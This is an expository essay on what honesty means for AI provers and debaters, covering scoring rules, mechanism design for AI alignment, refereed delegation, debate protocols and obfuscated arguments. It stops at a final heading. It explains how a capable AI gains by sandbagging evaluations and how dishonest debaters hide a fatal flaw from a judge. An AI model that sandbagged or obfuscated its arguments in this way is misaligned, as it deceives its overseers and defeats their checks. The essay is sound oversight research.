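Logicians define knowledge using the possible runs of a protocol, where a run is one complete history with all its inputs, coin tosses and messages. A player's view is everything it has seen so far in a run. The player knows a fact if the fact holds in every run that would have given the player the same view, regardless of what anyone can compute.

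This fits the graph game well. When the two graphs are not isomorphic, the coin landed the same way in every run where the prover receives a given H, so the prover knows how it landed. When they are isomorphic, the prover can receive the same H whichever way the coin landed, so it doesn't know.

The same definition gives an absurd result for Schnorr's protocol. Every run with the public value 13 has the secret 7, so anyone who sees the 13 would count as knowing the 7. The definition ignores the time it takes to compute the secret from the public value, and that time is Alice's only protection. Cryptography therefore needs a notion of knowledge that takes computing time into account. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, used such a notion, which they called practical knowledge, to define interactive proofs. They left open whether some formula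 about knowledge holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, supplied such a formula and showed that a variant of it characterises proofs of knowledge.

So the logicians' notion of knowledge and the cryptographers' can be made to agree, but neither is a notion of belief. In the logicians' basic definition, a player can't know something false, because the actual run is always one of the runs that fit its view. The prover that sent X + 1 in good faith had a false belief, which the logic can't represent. One could add belief by saying that a player believes whatever holds in every run it considers plausible. But the rules of the protocol don't determine which runs those are, so someone would have to specify them.

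The player also does not have to be aware of what it knows. The giant table of right answers from the graph game has a view, so it "knows" how the coin landed. An analyst attributes this kind of knowledge to the player from outside, and having it does not restrict what the player then asserts.

### Paying for sincere answers

Suppose a weather forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. She could say 0.7, or she could say 1 to sound sure of herself. Let q be her forecast, let b be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and pay her 1 − (b − q)². If she says 0.7, she gets 0.91 when it rains and 0.51 when it stays dry, so by her own lights she expects

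0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.

If she reports 1, she gets either 1 or nothing, and her expected payment is 0.70. In general, someone with belief p who reports q has an expected payment of 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. A payment rule that makes the sincere report the single best one is called a strictly proper scoring rule. This one is the quadratic rule, or Brier's rule.

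Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, pay a prover in this way. Their Merlin is neither good nor malicious, and simply wants as much money as he can get. Arthur gives him a formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false, and asks how many of the 2^n possible assignments make the formula true. For the formula "x1 or x2" the answer is 3 out of 4. The protocol has one round:

1. Merlin sends a number y. Arthur treats y/2^n as a forecast that a random assignment will make the formula true.
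2. Arthur picks one assignment at random and checks whether it does.
3. Arthur pays Merlin by the quadratic rule. (Azar and Micali's payment is twice the one above, which doesn't affect the incentives.)

Merlin's expected payment is 0.8125 if he says 3, and 0.75 if he says 2 or 4. With 100 variables, he still sends one number and Arthur tests only one of the 2^100 assignments, whereas sum-check would take 100 rounds. Arthur never verifies the count. He relies on Merlin wanting to be paid and having unlimited computing power.

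For the first time, the prover's beliefs affect what it sends. With the clerk in Merlin's place, the program prints 3, but he is convinced that the right count is 4. He is certain that sending 4 would earn him the full payment of 1, and he thinks sending 3 would earn him 0.9375. If he wants to earn as much as possible, he will overrule the program and send his own wrong answer. The scoring rule makes him report his belief sincerely, which leads him to depart from the protocol. Azar and Micali avoid this problem by assuming a Merlin who can work out every count, so that his beliefs are always correct.

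The incentive to send the exact count can also be extremely weak. With 100 variables, a count that is off by one gives a forecast that is off by 2^−100, which lowers the expected payment by the square of that, 2^−200. That is enough for an ideal Merlin, who prefers any gain to none, but a prover with any computing costs would do better to send a good estimate.

If there is more than one question, Merlin might also lie in an early answer to earn more on later ones. To prevent this, Azar and Micali multiply each successive payment by a further factor of Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the least that Merlin can expect to lose by giving a wrong answer. All the later payments together are then worth less than Δ, so a lie always costs Merlin more than it can earn him later. But if Δ is 2^−200, the payment for the second answer is only about 2^−200 times the payment for the first.

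With a fixed number of rounds, paid provers can probably solve harder problems than unpaid ones. Azar and Micali prove that this advantage disappears when the number of rounds can grow polynomially, because both kinds of protocol then solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The scoring rule gives a prover that has beliefs and wants the reward a reason to be sincere, but it doesn't test whether the prover is sincere. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* describes the rational prover as one that "may lie, but only to increase his payment". A prover that cares about something else, such as getting Arthur to believe a particular falsehood, may lie and accept the lower payment, whereas sum-check's guarantee holds whatever the prover wants.

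A scoring rule also needs an outcome. In *The Query Complexity of Scoring Rules*, Azar and Micali (2012) define the payment as a function of the expert's report and the state of the world that comes about. Arthur can produce an outcome with little computation by testing one assignment, and the forecaster's employer can wait until tomorrow. In the vacation debate, if Alice says there is a 0.7 chance that the traveller would enjoy Alaska more than Bali, nobody can score her, because the traveller takes only one of the trips. One could pay Alice according to the judge's verdict instead, but the rule would then reward a sincere forecast of the verdict, which may be wrong about the trips.

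### Honesty and obedience

Economists who study mechanism design choose rules for people who have private information and interests of their own, such as bidders in an auction. Much of the field relies on the revelation principle. According to this principle, if a set of rules leads to a certain outcome when each agent plays as well as it can, then there are other rules, with the same outcome, under which agents are asked for their private information and each does best by answering truthfully. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit the economist Roger Myerson with a more general version, published in 1982, in which agents also take actions.

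When agents both report and act, the rules, or mechanism, must secure both honesty, which means reporting one's private information truthfully, and obedience, which means then doing what the mechanism recommends. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies these two requirements to AI agents. An agent's private information, called its type, consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the world and the quality of the signals it will receive. The agent reports a type, the mechanism recommends a plan, the agent sees a private signal, and then it acts. Its payoff is what it gets from the outcome plus a reward from the mechanism.

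It isn't enough to deter dishonesty and disobedience separately. Suppose a designer supervises capable agents closely and leaves weak ones alone, and a capable agent faces these payoffs:

| The agent | Then obeys | Then disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its true capability | 2 | 0 |
| Pretends to be weaker | 1 | 5 |

An agent gains nothing by lying if it then obeys, or by disobeying if it has reported truthfully, but it gains by doing both because nobody is watching. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation, and their incentive condition rules it out along with lying alone and disobeying alone.

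In one of their applications, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that the AI can observe and the designer can't. An AI of capability c can take any action up to c, and it prefers an action higher than the right one by a bias b. The designer sets a cap on its actions. If the designer knew c and b, the best cap would be the lower of c and 1 − b. Suppose bias grows with capability, with b = 0.4c − 0.1. An AI of capability 0.75 should get a cap of 0.75, but one of capability 1 should get only 0.7. The stronger AI therefore gains by scoring low on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. When bias grows with capability, the designer does no better by evaluating the AI than by setting a single cap for every AI.

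If bias shrinks instead, with b = 0.5 − 0.4c, the caps are 0.75 and 0.9, and the stronger AI has no reason to hide its capability. The model assumes that an AI can conceal a capability but can't fake one, much as Alice can fail Schnorr's test on purpose but Bob can't reliably pass it.

An obedient agent does what the designer prescribes, much like an honest prover following the protocol. An honest agent reports its private information, including its beliefs, much like a truthful speaker. Bergemann and colleagues let those beliefs differ from the designer's, so an agent can be honest but mistaken. Because honesty and obedience are separate conditions, an agent can also meet only one of them, as the clerk does.

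One limit to the resemblance is that a report needn't be an assertion. Bergemann and colleagues count test scores, proposed actions, track records and behaviour during training as reports. An AI that deliberately does badly in a test has therefore misreported its type without saying anything. A truthful speaker could do the same, because it is restricted only in what it asserts. Bergemann and colleagues add that a system could come to misreport without understanding its situation, if training removes only the misconduct that gets detected.

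Their framework also relies on rewards, as rational proofs do, and what rewards can achieve depends on what the designer can measure. If the designer can measure the state of the world exactly but not the agent's actions, scoring can reveal what the agent believes about that state, but not differences in what it wants or can do. If the designer can measure neither, rewards are futile. Even where the incentives work, the result guarantees only that honest and obedient play is one equilibrium, and there may be others. Ruling them out would help prevent collusion between agents, but Bergemann and colleagues leave that to future work.

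The proof of the revelation principle requires the mechanism to compute the agent's strategy, which is generally impossible when the mechanism is a verifier limited to polynomial time and the agent is a prover with unlimited computing power. Suppose that under the original mechanism, an agent of some type would have sent a misleading message and then acted on the reply. Under the new mechanism, the agent reports its type. The mechanism then computes what message that type would have sent and how it would have acted on the reply, and recommends that action. The agent has no reason to lie about its type, because the recommended action already reflects any misleading message that would have benefited it.

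Finally, honesty and obedience can't conflict in this framework, because honesty applies to the report and obedience to what comes afterwards. But in a debate, following instructions mostly means making assertions to a judge. Suppose a debater believes that Alaska is the better trip, and the designer, after asking for its view, assigns it to argue for Bali. If it tells the designer "Alaska" and then tells the judge that Bali is better, it has been both honest and obedient in Bergemann and colleagues' sense, even though it has told the judge something it doesn't believe.

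## Whose answer does an honest debater report?

Proving that a debate favours the right answer requires a definition of the right answer. In their theorems on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as whatever a fixed procedure would output if somebody carried it out in full and asked people wherever it called for a judgement. An honest debater therefore has to report what those people would say, even when it is sure that they are wrong.

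### Running the program as given

The idea is easiest to see when the procedure is an ordinary computer program. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) considers a client with a weak computer that has several servers run a program for it. The servers may cheat or make mistakes, but the client still gets the correct output as long as one of them is honest. "Honest" has its usual sense for provers here, and also in *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), which studies a closely related setting. That paper calls the other kind of prover "malicious", a term that would cover a server with a faulty memory chip.

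Suppose a program starts from 1 and, eight times, doubles the number and adds 1. One server returns 511 and the other 507, and the client can run only one step itself. It asks both servers for their values after step 4, the halfway point, and both report 31. It then asks about step 6, where they report 127 and 126, and step 5, where both report 63. The servers first disagree at step 6, so the client computes 2 × 63 + 1 = 127 and accepts 511. Each question halves the number of steps left to search, so a program with a million steps takes about 20 questions.

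The method works only if all honest servers get exactly the same values. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to neural networks, where rounding can prevent this. Computers round off when they add, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Two honest servers could disagree, and the client would reject one of them. *Verde* fixes the order of the additions on every machine. This slowed a language model with a billion parameters by about 60%, a small slowdown compared with cryptographic proofs, which take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

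The question of whose answer an honest server reports hardly comes up here, because the program determines the answer and the client can recompute any step.

### Steps that only people can take

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind procedures that a computer can't finish alone. One of their examples is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, to find out whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and then do the statistics. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement.

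In the theory, the instructions are a program M, and a human-judgement oracle O answers the questions of judgement. The debaters and the judge can all ask O yes-or-no questions, but they can't see how it produces its answers. The answers are partly random, because two people may judge the same study differently. The judge consults O by asking a real person, while the debaters use what they learned in training to predict what a person would say.

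The black box is also why there are two debaters. Sum-check needs values that a human judge can't supply, and the problem extends beyond sum-check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that when computations can consult a black box, a single prover can't always convince a verifier of every correct answer in PSPACE.

Complexity theorists say that a result relativises if it still holds when all the parties have access to the same black box, whatever is in it. The PSPACE result for debate relativises. In the game where Alice and Bob take turns picking numbers, the judge checks the formula only at the numbers they picked, so the proof still works if checking it involves asking a person something. (A single prover can be enough in special cases, such as when changing a few human answers wouldn't change the output, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows.)

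If people always gave the same answer to the same question, debate could work much like refereed delegation. Alice would write out a full record of M's steps, and Bob would point to one step he says is wrong. The judge would check that step, asking a person if necessary, without having to read the rest of the record.

### A debate about probabilities

Since people's answers vary, there is no single right record for Alice to write out. In the main protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, she reports probabilities instead. Alice claims that M outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, Bob disputes this, and they go through M one step at a time:

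1. Alice reports the probability that the next bit of the record is 1, given the record so far. If the step is a question for people, this is the chance that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no larger than the probability that Alice reported, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
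4. Bob may stop the debate. The protocol tells him to do so if Alice has departed from it.
5. If Bob stops the debate, the judge collects a sample of answers to this one question. Alice wins if the share of yeses is close to her probability, and Bob wins if it isn't.
6. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the record is the verdict.

For example, if Alice reports 0.8 and the two random numbers are 0.55 and 0.70, the random numbers add up to 1.25. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.25, and the next bit is 1. Neither debater can steer the outcome, because the result is random as long as one of them chooses at random.

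To define completeness and soundness, let L be the set of questions for which M, consulting O, outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3. For all other questions the probability has to be below 1/3. A debate protocol prescribes three programs, A for Alice, B for Bob and V for the judge. It decides L with completeness c and soundness s, where c is above 1/2 and s below it, if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: if x is in L, then for every program B′ in Bob's place, V accepts with probability at least c when Alice runs A.
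- Soundness: if x is not in L, then for every program A′ in Alice's place, V accepts with probability at most s when Bob runs B.

A′ and B′ may take unlimited time. The debate is "doubly efficient" if A and B need only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this for c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. These odds are modest, but repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would cut the chance of error to about 1%.

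With a single prover, completeness involves no opponent, and the definition specifies no honest strategy for a false claim. In the debate definition, both conditions cover every possible opponent, and B is the honest strategy when the claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this definition as a formal version of the wish that "it is easier to tell the truth than to lie". "Easier" refers to the difference in computing time, and "truth" means membership in L, which depends on O's answers.

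The proof also requires that M not be too sensitive to small changes in people's answers. If the chance of a yes shifts by at most some small amount on every question, the chance that M outputs "yes" must shift by at most K times that amount. For a procedure that asks one question and outputs the reply, K is 1. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of M, so a huge task may need no more answers than a small one.

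That number can still be enormous. With K = 1 and the published constants, the judge collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question and rules against Alice if she is off by 1/600 or more. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, using somewhat different constants.) The theorem is about how the number of answers grows. Nobody could run the protocol with human judges using these constants, although a model trained to imitate them might stand in.

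### A test that people wrongly accept

According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the judge in this protocol awards a disputed debate to the prover "whose position is correct". The judge consults the oracle to determine which position that is, so a position counts as correct if it matches people's answers.

Suppose one step of the caffeine analysis is to decide whether a study used a valid statistical test. The test was invalid, and Alice is sure of this. But the mistake is subtle, and a person who reads the study will call the test valid with probability 0.8. Suppose also that the judge asks 100 people, and Alice wins if the share who say "valid" is less than 10 percentage points from her report.

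If Alice reports 0.8 and Bob disputes it, she wins about 98% of the time. If she reports her own view, 0, Bob stops the debate, about 80 of the 100 people say "valid", and she loses. Bob may well agree with her about the test, but the protocol still requires him to dispute that report. If he went by his own view and disputed a report of 0.8, he would almost always lose.

The protocol doesn't reward taking the judge's side, either. A report of 1 would lose to a dispute just as surely as a report of 0. It would lose even if the test were valid and Alice knew it, as long as one person in five would say it wasn't.

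If Bob doesn't challenge the 0.8, there is an 80% chance that the test will go on record as valid. Alice then has to work out the later steps as if it were valid, like the medieval respondent who had to deny that Plato was sitting. Neither debater can tell the judge about the mistake unless M includes a step in which people hear objections before they answer.

Alice is sincere when she reports 0.8 if the number means "a person would call this test valid with probability 0.8", because she believes that, but not if it means "this test is valid with probability 0.8", because she puts that probability at 0. The proof works under either reading.

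The definition of the protocol favours the first reading, since Alice's number should equal the chance that the next bit is 1. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues use both readings when they describe their example. Alice has to estimate "how likely a human is to say" that a study contains a clear flaw, but in the next sentence she has reported a "probability 3/4 that the study contains a flaw".

After training, the plan is to trust Alice's output without asking any people, unless Bob objects. A user who asks whether caffeine helps students learn and is told "yes" will take the answer as a statement about caffeine. But the theorem supports only a statement about what M would output, including the effects of any mistakes that people would make along the way.

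This distinction hardly matters for some questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the example of drafting a contract, where a court may ultimately decide what a clause means. A debater that correctly predicts the court's reading has, for practical purposes, understood the clause.

A laboratory can sometimes replace the human oracle. In one example from *Refereed Learning*, a researcher has to choose between two models that predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive experiment. Two competing provers report what the experiments show. If they disagree, the researcher picks one disputed result and runs that experiment herself. Apart from any measurement errors, an honest prover here reports facts about proteins, so a competent truthful speaker would report the same results.

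The validity of a statistical test is a harder case than either of these. It doesn't depend on what people think, but no experiment settles it, so the judge has to ask someone.

### When people are wrong in the same direction

Asking more people won't help with the statistical test. Each person has an 80% chance of being wrong, so if 101 people answer independently, the majority will almost always be wrong. If that chance were 20%, the majority would almost always be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can produce systematic errors like this one in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people less capable than the systems.

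M itself might avoid the problem. Instead of asking whether the test is valid, it could ask whether each student appears in the data only once, whether the groups were large enough, and so on, and combine the replies. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, observes that the theory already assumes such precautions, which he calls "a lot to ask of M." The theory assumes that M would give a safe answer if somebody ran it in full with real people, so M must already avoid the questions that people get wrong.

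Irving, who works on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a weaker assumption. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. People may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ, and nobody needs to know which ones. He then changes the rules of the debate to make Alice's case survive any errors of that extent:

- Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks certain questions.
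- The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
- Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the oracle, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's conclusion rests on the single question about the statistical test, Bob marks it, writes in "invalid", and wins. If her conclusion rests on the majority answer to nine questions, and people would say yes to all of them, he can still overturn it by changing five answers. With 21 such questions, he would need to change 11, one more than he can mark, so Alice wins.

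If people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of the answers, Bob could change exactly the ones they got wrong. A claim that survives every change he could make would therefore survive the correction of every error. So if Alice can successfully defend a claim, M would also have accepted it from people who made no errors. However, many correct claims will lose, because Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. He doesn't have to believe the answers he substitutes, so the rule doesn't make him a truthful speaker.

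The guarantee depends on whether μ is the distribution of questions that people normally face or the distribution of questions that trained debaters end up asking them, which may be very different. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, yet nearly all the questions in the debates could come from that 1%.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI systems to do safety research, gives reason to expect something like this. It argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers can run their trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but may not know the natural distribution. Whichever distribution they use, they still have to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of it.

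A classifier covering every possible question is also far too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a particular question, and he returns to his saved state each time, so he can't adapt to what he has heard. The judge tests him on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects. But Cliff must work out in advance which questions will matter, which could be very hard. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices during the debate but didn't see how to do it, because the questions in different branches of M may overlap.

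Wei Dai, a commenter, offered an analogy that makes the rule look too strict. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob can mark every one of them. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her answer without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how far the analogy applies, but a question about one study in one meta-analysis could be similar.

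Later debate protocols still rely on human answers. The last round of the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) goes to the human-judgement oracle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents an instance-optimal protocol, which roughly means that no other protocol does better on any particular problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a verifier who may make mistakes, and states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever applies the method has to supply both error rates.

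Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε, since many important questions have no known right answers to compare people's answers with. Irving suggested that where more time and expertise lead to more accurate answers, developers could use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges go wrong, provided they know μ. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It would set ε by how much caution still allows useful work, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

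## What should an honest debater do when nobody can find the flaw?

Even if people judged every small question correctly, a debate could end in the wrong verdict because of what the debaters don't know. Bob may be certain that Alice's argument contains a mistake but not know where it is, and Alice may not know either. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. Bob's truthful answer is "There is a flaw, but I can't find it," but under the early rules for debate, he loses if he says that.

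### A factor that nobody can find

For every odd prime p, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Better tests of this kind work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain the smaller prime, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. Under the older recursive rules, he has to choose which claim to debate next. Alice then divides that interval into ten smaller ones, and so on. If Bob guesses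 each time, the chance that he has picked the interval containing the factor in all of the first six rounds is one in a million, and a number this long takes about 300 rounds.

Barnes and Christiano used a number of this size in *Debate update* (2020) to show why the judge can't simply take Bob's word. Suppose Alice instead argues, correctly, that the number isn't prime. She cites the test and proves in two steps that it is reliable. Her opponent can now give the same reply Bob gave, "One of those two steps is wrong, but I can't tell which," though this time it is false. If the judge accepts the reply, an opponent can use it to defeat any long proof, and if the judge rejects it, obfuscated arguments win. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because every step of the correct argument is right and so is nearly every step of the obfuscated one.

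Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a debate, since a judge might see that proving a test reliable is much easier than finding factors. They were worried by what had happened in debates between people.

### Debates about physics

By this time, OpenAI's debates on physics puzzles used a structured format in which each debater broke an answer into sub-questions and the other could object to sub-answers. The debate then continued on one disputed point until the judge could decide it. Barnes and Christiano report that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

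The method is to find a statement that supports the false answer, sounds relevant, and has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts the statement and also asserts that the answer follows from it. Logic shows why this works. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can settle. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but which one depends on A. The debater can then split each claim in the same way, using a new unsettled statement B to replace "A" with two claims:

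- If B, then A.
- If "if B, then A" is true, then A.

If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds of splitting a false A, the debater has 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

An honest argument can look much the same. One honest argument about physics already had around 30 sub-questions when the debaters had expanded less than half of them. On the points that the judge could decide, the widest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano doubt that anyone can expect that of a judge.

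A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. According to a reply under the post, the reasons for suspecting obfuscation may be hard to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist may feel from experience that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't, but be unable to give a layperson an argument for it.

The evidence is limited because nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the arguments. But the debaters found the tactic in practice, which suggests that training could also lead AI systems to it.

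Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only if someone searching the argument at random would have found a flaw if the argument were wrong. That holds if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. Relying on small arguments is too limiting. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI's own computation may be quite short even when the version that people can judge is far too long to write out, and doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to produce that long version. Later researchers therefore tried to use robust arguments.

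### Putting a price on every subclaim

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates. He doesn't have to say where the flaw is. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, introduced the protocol in June 2025. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found and fixed an error in its main theorem. The steps below follow the corrected July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The designer chooses d, the number of times the debaters split a claim, and ρ, which sets how fragile Alice's argument may be.

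1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw comes out yes with Bob's probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
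4. A random draw picks one of these combinations, which makes the current claim come out as 1 (true) or 0 (false). If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they return to step 2 with it.
6. After d splits, Alice says once more whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. People then judge the last claim, and their answer replaces the random draw.

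The payments in step 4 start with a weight of 1/ρ^d, which grows by a factor of ρ each round until the final payment has a weight of 1. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

Bob's probability works like the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Alice buys a ticket at that price when she says "too low" and sells one when she says "too high". She can expect a profit only if she knows something that isn't reflected in Bob's probability.

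Suppose Alice defends a false claim that requires all of ten subclaims to be true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. For the subclaims, he gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one is false. Any combination drawn makes the main claim false, which agrees with his 0, so Alice earns nothing in step 4.

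Each subclaim taken alone now has a price of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected payment is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Her expected gain from saying "too high" is also zero. If she splits the subclaim into ten more and hides the error again, Bob gives each new subclaim a 1/100 chance of being false, and she still can't expect to gain. Bob uses these estimates to say that there is a flaw but he can't find it, and that reply now wins.

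Bob has to report probabilities for combinations of subclaims because the subclaims aren't independent. If he gave each one a separate 0.9 probability, all ten would be true with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. That contradicts the probability of 0 he gave the main claim, and Alice could exploit the difference. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same problem and told debaters to give each answer assuming the opponent's earlier claims were true.

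### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

Bob can also use this reply against a correct argument. Suppose Alice's claim is true and her argument depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob says that one of them is false but he can't tell which, so he gives each a 0.99 probability of being true. Alice picks one, knowing it is true, and earns 0.01. With ρ = 4 and one split, she would have earned 1/16, or 0.0625, if Bob had agreed with her from the start, so Bob does better by denying her true claim.

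To rule this out, the theorem requires Alice's argument to be stable. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each correct answer to her sub-questions to a wrong one with probability at most ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the mistakes are coordinated. In the argument with 100 subclaims, someone can pick one at random and make it false. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability only 1/100, but the conclusion is always wrong, so the argument isn't ρ-stable for any ρ below 100.

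(The mistake that Chen, Li and Xun corrected was in this definition. The earlier version used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version limits the overall chance that each answer is wrong.)

With a stable argument, Bob can't gain by misreporting. For example, with ρ = 4 and one split, the three payments have weights 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the claim is true and Alice says so, but Bob gives it probability 1 − ε instead of 1, and his prices for the subclaims are wrong by at most δ.

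- Alice's first payment is lower by ε/16 on average.
- She says "too low" about the main claim. By stability, the draw makes the claim false with probability at most 4δ, so she earns at least (ε − 4δ)/4.
- She picks the subclaim whose price is off by δ and says in which direction it is wrong. The human answer earns her δ.

In total, she gains at least −ε/16 + ε/4 − δ + δ = 3ε/16. Bob's errors on the subclaims cancel out, and he is penalized for his error on the main claim. The same cancellation works for any number of rounds, which is why the payments grow by a factor of ρ.

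Alice must also be able to answer every sub-question that her argument raises, a condition called provability. Irving replied in the forum discussion that, without this condition, one could make almost any argument stable by rewriting it with polynomials, much as sum-check does. There would then be plenty of independent evidence, but Alice might not be able to answer questions about it.

Suppose provability and stability each hold for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions. The theorem has two parts:

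- Completeness: some strategy for Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against every Bob, however powerful, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average payment to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that the designer chooses.

Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice can find only fragile arguments, the protocol may reject true claims, but a false claim won't earn her more. Developers can use her average reward to check whether training has worked. With ρ = 4 and one split, an Alice who is always right earns at least 0.0625 when both conditions always hold. One who is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.05625 plus η against a good enough Bob, so the check can tell them apart only if η is smaller than the difference of 0.00625.

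A smaller η raises the upper bound on Bob's size, which is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. Each of Bob's steps may run Alice's program once. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten, so the bound is useful only if each claim splits into very few subclaims. A much smaller Bob might do just as well.

### Are Bob's winning estimates beliefs?

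When one of ten subclaims is false and Bob has no idea which, he can reasonably believe that each has a 1/10 chance of being false. A truthful speaker in his place would report the same estimates. They are also calibrated, because if he gives them in many such cases, about a tenth of the subclaims Alice picks will turn out to be false.

The general proof builds Bob's estimates for one particular Alice instead of starting from what he believes. At first, Bob gives every combination the same probability. If some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the true answers by more than a small amount on average, the estimates shift in the direction the test indicates. This repeats until no such test works. The procedure is online gradient descent, and a standard result limits the number of corrections. Alice's choices of what to buy and sell amount to such a test, so she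 can't profit by more than a small amount.

Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but developers would have to find him by training.

Bob's estimate can succeed against a particular Alice even if he doesn't believe it. Suppose Bob has worked out that the third of the ten subclaims is false, and Alice always picks a subclaim at random and says its price is "too low". If Bob reports a 1/10 chance that each subclaim is false, which prices each at 0.9, Alice expects to earn nothing. But an Alice who also knew that the third subclaim was false would pick it, say "too high", and earn 0.9. A bookmaker likewise needs odds that his customers can't beat, and these may differ from the odds he believes.

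Bob is also penalized when he sincerely has no idea which subclaim is false but Alice knows. He reports 1/10 for each and loses 0.9. When a commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters can draw on the same abilities, as two copies of one model could. The guarantee would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model, so any protocol of this kind needs some assurance that Bob knows what Alice knows.

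### Picking a paper at random

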